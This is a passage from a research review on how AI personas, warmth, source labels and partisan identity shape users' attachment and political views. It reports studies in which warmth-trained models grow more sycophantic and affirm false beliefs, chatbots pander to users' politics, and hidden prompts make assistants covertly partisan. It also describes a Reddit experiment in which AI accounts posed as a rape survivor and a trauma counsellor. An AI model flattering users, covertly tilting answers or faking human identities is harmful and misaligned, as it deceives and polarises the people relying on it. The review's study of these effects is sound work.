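|---|---|
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.48 pp |
| Seems conscious (AI assistants in general) | +11.01 pp |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.34 pp |
| Engaging | +7.40 pp |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.04 pp |
| Likeable | +5.44 pp |
| Reliance | +2.71 pp |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 pp |
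| Helpful | +0.22 pp (−1.85 to 2.29) |

The model's behaviour changed how people saw the relationship much more than what they did with the model. Reliance increased only slightly, even though it was defined more broadly than in Yazan and colleagues' work. Here it meant wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and having used its information or acted on its advice. Participants also found the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful, which gives little reason to expect them to find the models' arguments more convincing.

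A month with a relationship-seeking model did change how much agency people saw in AI assistants. They thought that assistants seemed more conscious, and they moved 4.93 points towards believing that assistants really are conscious. A single session had no detectable effect on that belief a month later, and in the shorter trial by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, a human-like chatbot did not seem more conscious. One-off experiments may therefore underestimate how much agency people come to see in an assistant.

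Engagement, attachment and the sense of friendship peaked at a moderate dose of relationship-seeking (0.5), and people liked the full dose less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models and estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like a dose of 0.28, more than halfway to that peak. Relationship-seeking models' advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, partly because people came to like the colder versions more.

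Participants who discussed their own lives relied on the AI more than those who debated policy (+8.61 pp), were more comfortable confiding in it (+6.66 pp) and saw it more as a friend (+5.72 pp), though they found it 4.34 points less helpful. Most attachment to an assistant may therefore come from conversations that have nothing to do with politics. Each participant had only one kind of daily conversation, so the trial can't show whether someone who confides in an assistant about a divorce then gives more weight to its view of immigration.

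The trial also measured political attitudes. Participants rated their support for a policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation in which the model argued for it. But the 2025 paper gives no results for these ratings. Its analysis of influence, which also covers weekly conversations about moral dilemmas and donations to charity, is left to a separate manuscript. The largest trial of relationship-seeking AI therefore provides good evidence about attachment but none so far about political persuasion.

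Other studies of closeness do not fill this gap. In the charity experiment by Genç and colleagues, each extra point of perceived closeness to the chatbot was associated with a €1.00 larger donation. But the experiment did not randomize closeness, and generous people may feel closer to a chatbot that collects for charity. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships overall. The study focused on social life, not politics, so it does not show whether trust that builds up over weeks makes a chatbot's political tilt more influential.

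### Training for warmth changes the answers

Kirk and colleagues' steering also changed more than the model's manner. On benchmark tests, its average sycophancy score rose from 36.9 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at +1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. If the relationship-seeking versions prove more or less persuasive, part of the difference may come from what they said rather than from their manner.

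Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this link between manner and content directly. They took 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations and told GPT-4o to make each one warmer without changing its meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with correct answers, such as medical exam questions and questions about common misconceptions.

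The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals on average, according to the paper's main regression, though its abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France. The warm models were also about 40 per cent more likely than the originals to affirm false beliefs.

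Several checks point to warmth as the cause. The five warm models did about as well as the originals on mathematics, and four of them did on general tests of knowledge, so the training had not simply damaged them. The researchers also trained three models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. Prompting a model to be warm, without any training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

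Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up a habit from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind. Or the people who rate replies during training may reward friendliness over correctness. Developers may avoid the trade-off with better training methods. The five models are older than today's leading ones, so the effect may be larger or smaller in newer models. The tests also covered facts, not political opinions, and no users took part.

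Warmth could also make a model less persuasive by shortening its answers. The warm models wrote 734 characters per reply on average, compared with 877 for the originals. If shorter replies contain fewer facts, which Hackenburg and colleagues found most persuasive, a warm model that argues for a policy would lose some of its persuasiveness. That loss would count towards the total persona effect.

### Agreement matters more than a friendly tone

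Sycophancy combines manner and content. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (fawning) and excitement separately. Chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic scored 2.17 standard deviations higher than less sycophantic ones on agreement and 1.85 higher on obsequiousness, but only 0.46 higher on excitement. An enthusiastic tone is therefore a small part of what people notice about a sycophantic chatbot.

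*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varied agreement and tone separately. In one experiment, 804 Americans imagined being in a personal dispute in which an online crowd had judged them in the wrong. They then read an AI's reply, which either took their side or agreed with the crowd. Half the replies were warm and human-like, and half were neutral and machine-like.

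Replies that took people's side made them feel about 62 per cent more "in the right" and 28 per cent less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. Tone had no significant effect on either outcome, and it did not change the effect of agreement. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a tone effect of roughly 0.20 SD, so it rules out a large effect but not a small one. When another 800 people discussed a real conflict in live conversations, agreement again made them feel more in the right, by about 25 per cent.

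These were personal conflicts, where people have a stake in being right. Politics may work in a similar way, judging by *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 participants. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the first was about gun control and used GPT-4o, and the second covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare and used GPT-5. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* reports that participants in the gun-control experiment stated their position and how certain they were of it before the researchers assigned them to a chatbot.

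Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. A disagreeable chatbot, which challenged their views, had the opposite effect. The effect on extremity and certainty came from presenting facts on only one side. Validation, the part of the chatbot's behavior closest to a persona, made the conversation more enjoyable but did not drive the change in attitudes.

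That enjoyment could still matter over time. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to talk to them, so people who can pick their assistant may hear more one-sided facts. This would add to a persona's total effect on users' politics.

A more recent experiment did find a small effect of tone on a political question. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), participants read search results that were biased for or against ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. The accompanying message was either neutral or highly sycophantic. The bias had a strong effect on attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller but significant one. Most people know little about ranked-choice voting, and both effects were weaker among those who had come across it before, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts. If flattery made the biased information more persuasive,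 it would widen the gap in attitudes between people who saw favourable results and those who saw unfavourable ones, and a separate effect of tone does not show that it did.

Agreement can strengthen a belief even without offering new facts. As *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out, a chatbot will often say yes whether a user suggests that films are getting longer or that they are getting shorter. Its agreement is then worthless as evidence, but users may not realize this. The rule for updating a belief is

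new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the claim is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false)

Suppose a voter is 60 per cent sure that rent control reduces construction, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If they assume the assistant is three times as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one, its agreement raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent. But if the assistant agrees with everyone, its agreement is not evidence for the claim, so the voter should stay at 60 per cent, and the extra 22 points come from misjudging the assistant.

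### How chatbots adapt to a user's politics

Real products adjust to users' politics. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok with users simulated by a DeepSeek model. Each simulated user had one of five political identities, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and one of three manners: confrontational, curious or sympathetic. They discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology.

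The chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations, according to *AI Pandering*. They recommended different news sources to users with different politics and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views.

These conversations put more pressure on the chatbots than most do, because the simulated users were instructed to debate and win the other side over. Many real users just ask a question and leave. One measure of agreement also depended on the simulated users' own judgment of whether they had succeeded. The differences in recommended news sources are harder to dismiss because they do not depend on that judgment. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), whose title states its finding, involved real people, who rated how closely a model's political explanations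 matched their own views.

Giving a persona its own political identity seems to weaken this pull only slightly. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 450 policy dilemmas and scored their answers from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Some prompts included the user's opinion, some described the user's political group, and some did both. The models that shifted most in response to opinions were not necessarily the ones that shifted most in response to identities, and the two together usually had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

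Fu and colleagues then gave five of the models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. This changed the models' starting positions but had little effect on how far they shifted toward the user's views. To illustrate with invented numbers, a conservative persona might start at +4 instead of −2, yet still move about 3 points left for a progressive user. A model's average political tilt is therefore a poor guide to what any particular user will read.

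### Stronger beliefs instead of changed ones

Together, these findings suggest that warmth may strengthen users' existing beliefs instead of moving users towards the model's own lean. Suppose two voters' support for rent control is 70 and 30 out of 100, and the model leans in favour. If the model argues for rent control, both voters might move up, to 73 and 33. If a warmer version agrees with each voter instead, they might move to 73 and 27. Average support would stay at 50, but the voters would be further apart.

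No experiment has yet tested this whole sequence. The table shows which parts each study covers.

| Study | Varied warmth | Measured people's views | Political topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes, separately from agreement | Yes | No |
| Yazan and colleagues | Yes, with the same arguments | Yes | Fictional public budget |
| Rathje and colleagues | No, varied agreement | Yes | Yes |
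| Bisbee and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Fu and colleagues | No, varied political persona | No | Yes |

Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment provides direct evidence about the first step, from warmth to agreement, and Rathje and colleagues' about the second, from agreement to more extreme political views. The two audits of political sycophancy are only consistent with the idea, because they show that models adapt to users' politics but not that warmer models do so more. The Harborview experiment is not evidence for or against it, because its script stopped the warm assistant from giving in to users.

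Even if both steps hold in politics, one conversation may have only a small effect, roughly the increase in the chance of agreement multiplied by the difference agreement makes. Suppose an agreeing answer leaves people 5 points more extreme than a challenging one, an invented figure. If training for warmth makes agreement 11 percentage points more likely, as it did for false factual beliefs, the average effect is 0.11 × 5, or about half a point. The effect could be larger for people who talk to the same assistant often, or for models much warmer than the ones Ibrahim and colleagues trained.

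The idea also applies mainly to assistants that nobody has told to persuade. The courteous models in Lin and colleagues' election experiments still moved people towards the candidate the models were assigned to support. Clear instructions to persuade can evidently outweigh any tendency a polite model has to give in. Without such instructions, a warm model's agreeableness would reinforce the effect of its political lean on users who share that lean and counteract it on those who don't. Users may not notice either influence when the model agrees with them. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased.

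## How perceived expertise, neutrality and identity affect persuasion

Users' impressions of an assistant can change even when its answers stay the same. A campaign could present the same model as a neutral tool, an expert or a loyal party member, and voters might weigh the same arguments differently in each case.

### Changing the label but not the words

In a source-label experiment, everyone reads the same text or talks to the same model, and researchers randomly vary only who participants think is speaking. Because the arguments stay the same, any difference in persuasion is part of the direct persona effect.

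*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* explains what other study designs test. Comparing AI-written and human-written messages without naming either source tests the writing, while naming the true source of each tests the writing and the source's reputation together. People rated AI-written vaccination messages above those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention when they didn't know the sources, but preferred the agency's messages when they did. These ratings don't show whether the messages changed anyone's opinion.

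In a live conversation, researchers can keep the model and its instructions the same but not every sentence, because people write differently depending on who they think they are talking to. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, participants who thought they were talking to an AI used about five fewer distinct words than those who thought they were talking to an expert. The method also depends on participants believing what they are told about their conversation partner.

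### Human experts, AI experts and ordinary people

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some were told the message came from "an expert AI model", some that it came from "a policy expert", and the rest were told nothing about its author. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 percentage points on average. With the AI label, it rose 1.04 points less than with the human label (95 per cent interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more) and 0.11 points more than with no label (from 1.73 less to 1.96 more).

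Neither difference was significant, but the first interval includes a human advantage of nearly 3 points, about 30 per cent of the average effect. Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people had strong views on, so that opinions could change easily. According to the elaboration likelihood model, source cues matter most in such cases, which makes the lack of a clear effect more informative.

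Calling the AI an expert did not make the message detectably more persuasive than leaving the author blank. This is weak evidence about expertise, because the word "expert" could have made the message more persuasive while the word "AI" made it less so, cancelling out the effect. Readers of the unlabelled message also disagreed about who wrote it, with 39 per cent thinking it was a person and 31 per cent an AI.

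In *Artificial Influence?*, Natasha Goel and colleagues found a case in which the label did matter. The 1,690 American participants each held at least one false or unsupported belief. They talked to ChatGPT-4o for up to five rounds, thinking their partner was ChatGPT, an expert on the topic or a fellow respondent who disagreed with them. All three versions made people less certain, and 29 per cent switched to the accurate alternative. The expert label reduced certainty significantly more than the fellow-respondent label did, but the ChatGPT label did not.

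The expert and the fellow respondent were both supposedly human, so expertise probably explains the gap between them. The result doesn't establish that an expert is more persuasive than ChatGPT, since one label can differ significantly from a baseline and another fall just short without the two differing significantly from each other. People who saw AI as especially objective or knowledgeable did not respond more strongly to the ChatGPT label. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) reports that the conversations reduced certainty in most of the false beliefs, including that fraud was widespread in the 2020 election, but not in those about the causes of climate change or the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

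The conspiracy experiment in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* detected no effect of labelling the chatbot an "AI" or an "expert". This was a weaker test of whether it matters that people think their partner is human than it sounds, because the "expert" label never said that the expert was human. In comments afterwards, 45 per cent of the people who saw that label clearly described their partner as human and 21 per cent suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. The researchers also report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit one statistical model than another, of about 518,000 to 1 against any effect of label or tone. That figure compares a simple model with one that adds six terms for the label, the tone and their combinations, so it is strong evidence against the whole set of terms but much weaker evidence against a small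 effect of the label alone.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* and found that a chatbot weakened these beliefs much more when it was presented as a person. Their 554 participants, all with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine, described a conspiracy theory they believed. Some then debated it for three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4, which was labelled as either an AI or a person. The supposed person was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, each with a backstory. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 under the AI label and 13 under the human label, a difference of 5.9 points (2.6 to 9.2). The choice among the three human personas made no difference.

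The researchers expected the AI label to persuade more, which makes the result harder to attribute to wishful analysis. The study's main weakness is that they removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of those given the human label. The people who remained may have been easier to persuade in general. Including the 87 would shrink the human label's advantage from 5.9 points to about 4 if they had changed their minds as much as the AI group did, and to less than 2 if they hadn't changed their minds at all.

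Another kind of experiment adds an AI label to an unlabelled chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. Attitudes moved 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one, though a notice of the chatbot's purpose and instructions roughly halved the shift. The AI label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98 per cent of every group recognized that they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30 per cent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

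| Experiment | Format and topic | Labels compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | One message, little-known policies | AI expert or human expert | None detected (1.0 pp in favour of the human) |
| *Artificial Influence?* | Up to five rounds, false political beliefs | Human expert or fellow respondent | Expert stronger |
| *Artificial Influence?* | Same | ChatGPT or fellow respondent | None detected |
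| *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* | Two rounds, conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs | AI or "expert" | None detected |
| Ballot and colleagues | Three rounds, COVID-19 conspiracy theories | AI or non-expert human | 5.9 pp in favour of the human |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Two to six rounds, British policies | AI label or no label | None detected (at most about 2 pp either way) |

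Format can't explain the pattern, because conversations produced clear differences in some cases and none in others. Having a human source doesn't explain it on its own either. If being human added as much as Ballot and colleagues found, the fellow respondent in Goel and colleagues' experiment should have been more persuasive than ChatGPT, but they report no such advantage.

The source's influence may depend on the topic. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people distrust AI more on questions about their own health, and that opinion of chatbots in general may have worsened since the earlier experiments. The first suggestion does not fit well with the elaboration likelihood model, under which the source should matter less when people have a personal stake. Expertise should matter more on factual questions than on questions of value. Goel contrasts the claim that immigrants commit more crime,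 which evidence can settle, with the view that there is too much immigration, which may rest on ideas of fairness or national identity. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of question directly.

Some of the conflict may be noise. A human advantage of a little under 3 points would fall within the intervals reported by both Gallegos and colleagues and Ballot and colleagues. That advantage would be small compared with the effect of the arguments, and an openly artificial assistant with a human name might not gain any of it.

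### Perceived neutrality

An assistant may be persuasive partly because people see it as politically neutral. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this by challenging that impression just before a conversation. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 then argued for the economists' view over three rounds of conversation.

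One group saw no message beforehand. Another read that AI systems may have biases, with no mention of their direction. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the participant opposed. The strongest version added true details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, such as a donation to that party, and a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

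Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or 30 percentage points. It fell by 0.93 points with the lighter partisan warning and 0.86 with the stronger one, so the warnings made the model 23 and 28 per cent less persuasive (intervals of 9 to 35 and 16 to 40 per cent). Among people who had agreed strongly with the belief, 34.4 per cent abandoned it without a warning and 22.1 per cent with the stronger warning.

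Nearly three-quarters of the effect therefore survived, though that may be an overestimate. The researchers had selected people who agreed with the belief at least moderately, and some would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation about it. Every participant had one, so the study could not measure that change separately. If it accounted for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, the stronger warning would have removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00, or 34 per cent of the real effect.

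Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, according to a language model that compared pairs of transcripts. The persuasion knowledge model predicts this response when people think a source has a motive. The finding also suggests that a warning might work better here than it did with biased autocomplete because a suspicious user can object to the AI straight away in a conversation. The warnings' effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

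Suspicions of partisanship seem to matter more than doubts about accuracy. Both warnings about partisan bias weakened persuasion significantly more than the message about unspecified bias. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people. A 174-word passage on AI's errors and biases lowered trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article.

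Contrary to the machine heuristic, people don't always start out thinking that a machine is neutral. In a study by Ballot and colleagues, participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human by about half a standard deviation, even though the same AI model wrote both sets of messages. In the researchers' statistical analysis, this difference in perceived neutrality accounted for 3.9 of the 5.9 points that separated the two labels. But participants rated neutrality after the debate, so they may have described a partner as neutral because it had just convinced them. Perceived agency was unrelated to belief change in the AI group (a correlation of 0.02), which doesn't support the idea that users must see a mind behind the arguments to be persuaded.

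A persona that sounds like a supporter of one party could lose influence over the other party's supporters in much the same way, whether or not the model's answers actually favour a party. It might gain influence over supporters of the party it seems to back, but DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test this, because they only told people that the model favoured their opponents.

### Chatbots that speak for a party

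Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, asked about 3,300 people in Britain and the United States for their position on an issue, then showed them a counterargument written by a language model. The counterargument's supposed author said they belonged to the reader's party or the opposing party, or mentioned no party. The researchers also varied its evidence, tone and openness to compromise.

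None of this detectably changed people's political attitudes. Mentioning a party, even the reader's own, made a thoughtful and respectful reply 4 to 5 percentage points less likely, while a respectful tone made such a reply 9 points more likely. The comparison is useful because one version mentioned no party, but each person read only one counterargument, so the attempt at persuasion was weak in every condition.

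In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans talk to a GPT-4.1 chatbot for up to four exchanges about an issue of their choice. The chatbot spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The researchers compared the results with those for a chatbot that shared both the participant's party and opinion.

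A chatbot from the other party that agreed with the participant had the largest effects. It narrowed the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 5.3 points, and the distance they saw between the parties on the issue by 9.6 points. A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed with them narrowed these gaps by 3.1 and 4.6 points, but mainly by making participants colder towards their own party and more distant from its views. Reduced polarization therefore doesn't always mean that people feel warmer towards the other party.

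The participants' own positions on the issue did not change detectably. At least four weeks later, nearly all the other effects had disappeared, except that people who had talked to a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them still thought the party stood further from their view.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar short-lived goodwill in five experiments with 3,960 partisans. The chatbots answered as typical members of the opposing party. After spending ten minutes asking a "Republican" chatbot about environmental policy, Democrats rated Republicans at 29 on a 100-point warmth scale, compared with 17 among Democrats who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. In a later experiment, most of the gain had faded within a week.

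Behaviour also changed a little. After talking to a chatbot from the other party about immigration, 67 per cent of participants chose to talk with a real opponent rather than spend three minutes contemplating their own death, compared with 61 per cent of those who had talked about cats and dogs.

The chatbots exaggerated the difference between Republicans and Democrats. On a 1 to 5 scale of concern for the environment when shopping, the Republican chatbot scored 3.1 and real Republicans 3.7, while the Democratic chatbot scored 4.6 and real Democrats 4.1. Democrats still learned from the Republican chatbot because they had thought Republicans were even less concerned than it suggested. An exaggerated partisan persona could mislead a user whose beliefs were more accurate to begin with.

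These results carry over poorly to ordinary assistants. Participants in the environmental experiments had to find out what the other party thinks, so the chatbot's party was the subject of the conversation, whereas someone who asks Maya about rent control wants to know about rents. Kim and colleagues also had no chatbot without a party, and their chatbots' arguments changed with the party. The experiments give good evidence that a brief exchange with a stated partisan can change feelings about that party, but they don't show whether stating a party makes a policy argument more or less convincing than the same argument from an assistant with no party.

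### Invented identities on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested invented identities on people who did not know they were dealing with an AI. Over about four months, AI accounts posted 1,783 comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The accounts' false identities included a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

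The researchers' extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), presents the work as a field experiment on persuasion and personalization. The experiment measured success by the "delta", a symbol that users award to a comment that has changed their view. The marketing site Britopian reports that the accounts earned deltas at up to six times the human rate, and that the system inferred users' personal traits from their past posts and adapted its replies to them.

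That figure can't isolate the effect of the false identities, because the comments also used fluent arguments and personal tailoring, and the human comparison came from whoever happened to reply. A delta is also a user's public acknowledgment that a comment was persuasive, made on a forum where people go to have their minds changed.

The experiment's ethical failure is clearer than its finding. NPR's *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI* (2025) reports that the researchers did not get permission from the people they experimented on. Forum users had agreed to have their opinions challenged only by other people, and some may have responded to invented accounts of trauma as if they were real. Reddit threatened to sue. The forum's moderators argued that publication would encourage similar experiments, and the team eventually decided not to publish, according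 to The Decoder. Goel argues that such research damages the trust that other researchers depend on.

### How people judge AI campaigners

People may think less of a campaign that openly uses AI, even if its arguments are persuasive. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk. Each participant read that the campaign wanted either to inform or to persuade them, and that they would talk to either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

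The table shows how each feature changed people's answers on 7-point scales. Asterisks mark significant differences.

| Judgement | Persuading instead of informing, US / UK | AI instead of human, US / UK |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens my freedom to decide | +0.87* / +0.79* | +0.19* / +0.27* |
| Acceptable | −0.50* / −0.57* | −0.58* / −0.55* |
| Has a positive impact | −0.30* / −0.31* | −0.44* / −0.31* |
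| Would avoid future campaign contact | +0.42* / +0.56* | +0.38* / +0.50* |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.38* / +0.40* | +0.55* / +0.48* |
| Willing to take part | −0.18 / −0.23* | +0.02 / −0.03 |

People objected to persuasion mainly as a threat to their freedom. Their objection to AI was more about how campaigns ought to behave. In both the United States and Britain, the use of AI increased agreement that "this kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate" more than persuasive intent did. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected the penalty for combining AI and persuasion to be larger than the two separate penalties added together. They found no sign of this in the United States, and in Britain the combined penalty was smaller than that sum.

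Participants judged a description rather than a conversation, and people who disapprove may still be influenced. In the 2026 label experiment, nearly all the British adults who talked to a campaign's chatbot knew it was an AI, yet their attitudes still moved about 13 points when they were not told its purpose. Disapproval could limit influence if it leads people to hang up or close the window, but the AI label had no detectable average effect on willingness to take part. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot than others were.

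The same preference was stronger when the partner was a political opponent. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured how long partisans would be willing to contemplate their own death to avoid a three-minute talk with a political opponent. The average was 9.7 minutes when the opponent was human and 5.1 when it was an AI. A campaigner that is obviously an AI may therefore reach some voters who would refuse to talk to a person. But the disapproval it attracts also gives campaigns a reason to pass it off as human.

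## Whether a persona raises the stakes of a political tilt

A chatbot that speaks for a party has an obvious political lean. An ordinary assistant's answers may also tilt politically, even though it doesn't openly take a side. If a persona makes an assistant more influential, any tilt in its answers should matter more. How much more depends on the size of the tilt, how often users encounter it and how far it moves them.

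### Which way models lean

Researchers usually measure tilt by giving a model a political questionnaire. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three such questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six models leaned left on all three. On 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans 57 to 63 per cent of the time. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, they did so 75 to 82 per cent of the time.

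The lean depended heavily on who seemed to be asking. On 500 partisan questions, models answered more like Democrats 70 to 77 per cent of the time when the asker gave no identity. The figure fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 per cent for a progressive Democrat. Törnberg and Schimmel also had the models name the answer the asker wanted to hear. When the asker gave no identity, they named the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time. This suggests that a questionnaire partly measures sycophancy towards an academic whom the model imagines is asking.

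A simpler explanation for part of the imbalance is that a model that already gives mostly Democratic answers has little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel note that the models that leaned furthest left also moved furthest right for a Republican, and they take this as a sign of accommodation. But those models also had further to move to reach the same end point.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) also reports that most leading models lean left of centre, but that the evidence on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is mixed. Some evaluations place Grok with the left-leaning majority, but another found that it was the only one of eight models to lean right. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall, a political economist there, and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to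 the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of open-ended answers to about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased from five political angles. One of OpenAI's own models grades the answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage, language that amplifies the user's slant, and political opinions presented as the model's own. GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent better than earlier models, and OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses about subjects such as recipes and computer code. If 0.5 per cent of responses concerned politics, up to 2 per cent of those could be biased under this estimate.

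In OpenAI's test, an assistant that says "I think" about a contested policy loses marks whichever side it takes, so one feature of a persona counts as a form of tilt. A persona can also work against tilt. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic has trained Claude to have "even-handedness" as a character trait since early 2024.

Most audits send questions to a model through a programming interface, without any user's history. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), instead tested the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in five US states with competitive Senate races. In the last four days before the 2026 midterm elections, a browser extension put the same questions to each account twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not told the memory setting,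 rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

Answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's own party when memory was on. Personalization changed answers by about 0.1 points overall on the seven-point scale, mostly through what they emphasized rather than their tone or sources. Two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. These preliminary figures measure the slant of answers, not changes in users' opinions. Memory is also distinct from a persona, but many products combine the two, and an assistant that remembers its users may give them slightly more partisan answers.

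### Experiments with tilted chatbots

A large hidden tilt can influence people's politics. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a neutral, liberal or conservative version of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions produced the tilt, for example by telling the model to respond as a radical left Democrat. Participants did not know that their model might be biased.

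In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, before and after asking the chatbot about them. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative version roughly quadrupled the odds of a larger conservative shift compared with the neutral version, among both Democrats and Republicans. The liberal version moved people no further than the neutral one on those topics, perhaps because the neutral version also moved members of both parties to the left.

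In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. After consulting the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut the share for education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal chatbot raised the share for education by 5.0 points and cut the share for public safety by 6.6.

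In the task on obscure topics, about 81 per cent of users began by asking the chatbot what the topic was, and only about 6 per cent sought its opinion. In the budget task, 48 per cent asked for its opinion. The chatbot's tilt affected the results of both tasks, so it can apparently influence users who don't treat the chatbot as an adviser. The experiment can't show whether treating it as an adviser increases the effect, because the tasks differed in many other ways.

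About 54 per cent of participants who talked to a tilted version recognized the bias, and they shifted about as much as those who did not. As in the search experiments, this comparison was not randomized. People who said they knew more about AI than average seemed somewhat less affected, but the evidence is weak and inconsistent across the tasks.

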